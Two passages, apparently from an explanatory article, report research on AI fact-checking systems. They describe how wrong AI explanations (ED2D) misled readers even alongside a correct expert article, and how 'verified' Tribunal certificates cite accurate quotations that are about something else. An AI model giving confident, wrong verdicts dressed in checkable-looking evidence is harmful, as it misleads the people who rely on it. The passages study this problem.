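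Adding a correct article by a human expert reduced some of the harm from the wrong explanation, but readers who saw both did clearly worse than readers who saw only the article. On false claims, accuracy was 81% with the article alone and 68% with both. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiment shows that a wrong explanation can mislead people who also read a correct one, but not how long the mistaken belief lasts.

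The ED2D explanations gave readers a transcript and sources, and most readers who saw a wrong verdict on a false claim still accepted it. A Tribunal certificate likewise includes a checked quotation, yet about one in five certificates is wrong. Someone who received the certificate about veganism and the prank website could look up the quotation and find it word for word in the cited passage. Han and colleagues did not test whether a "verified" label makes readers less likely to notice that the passage is about something else.
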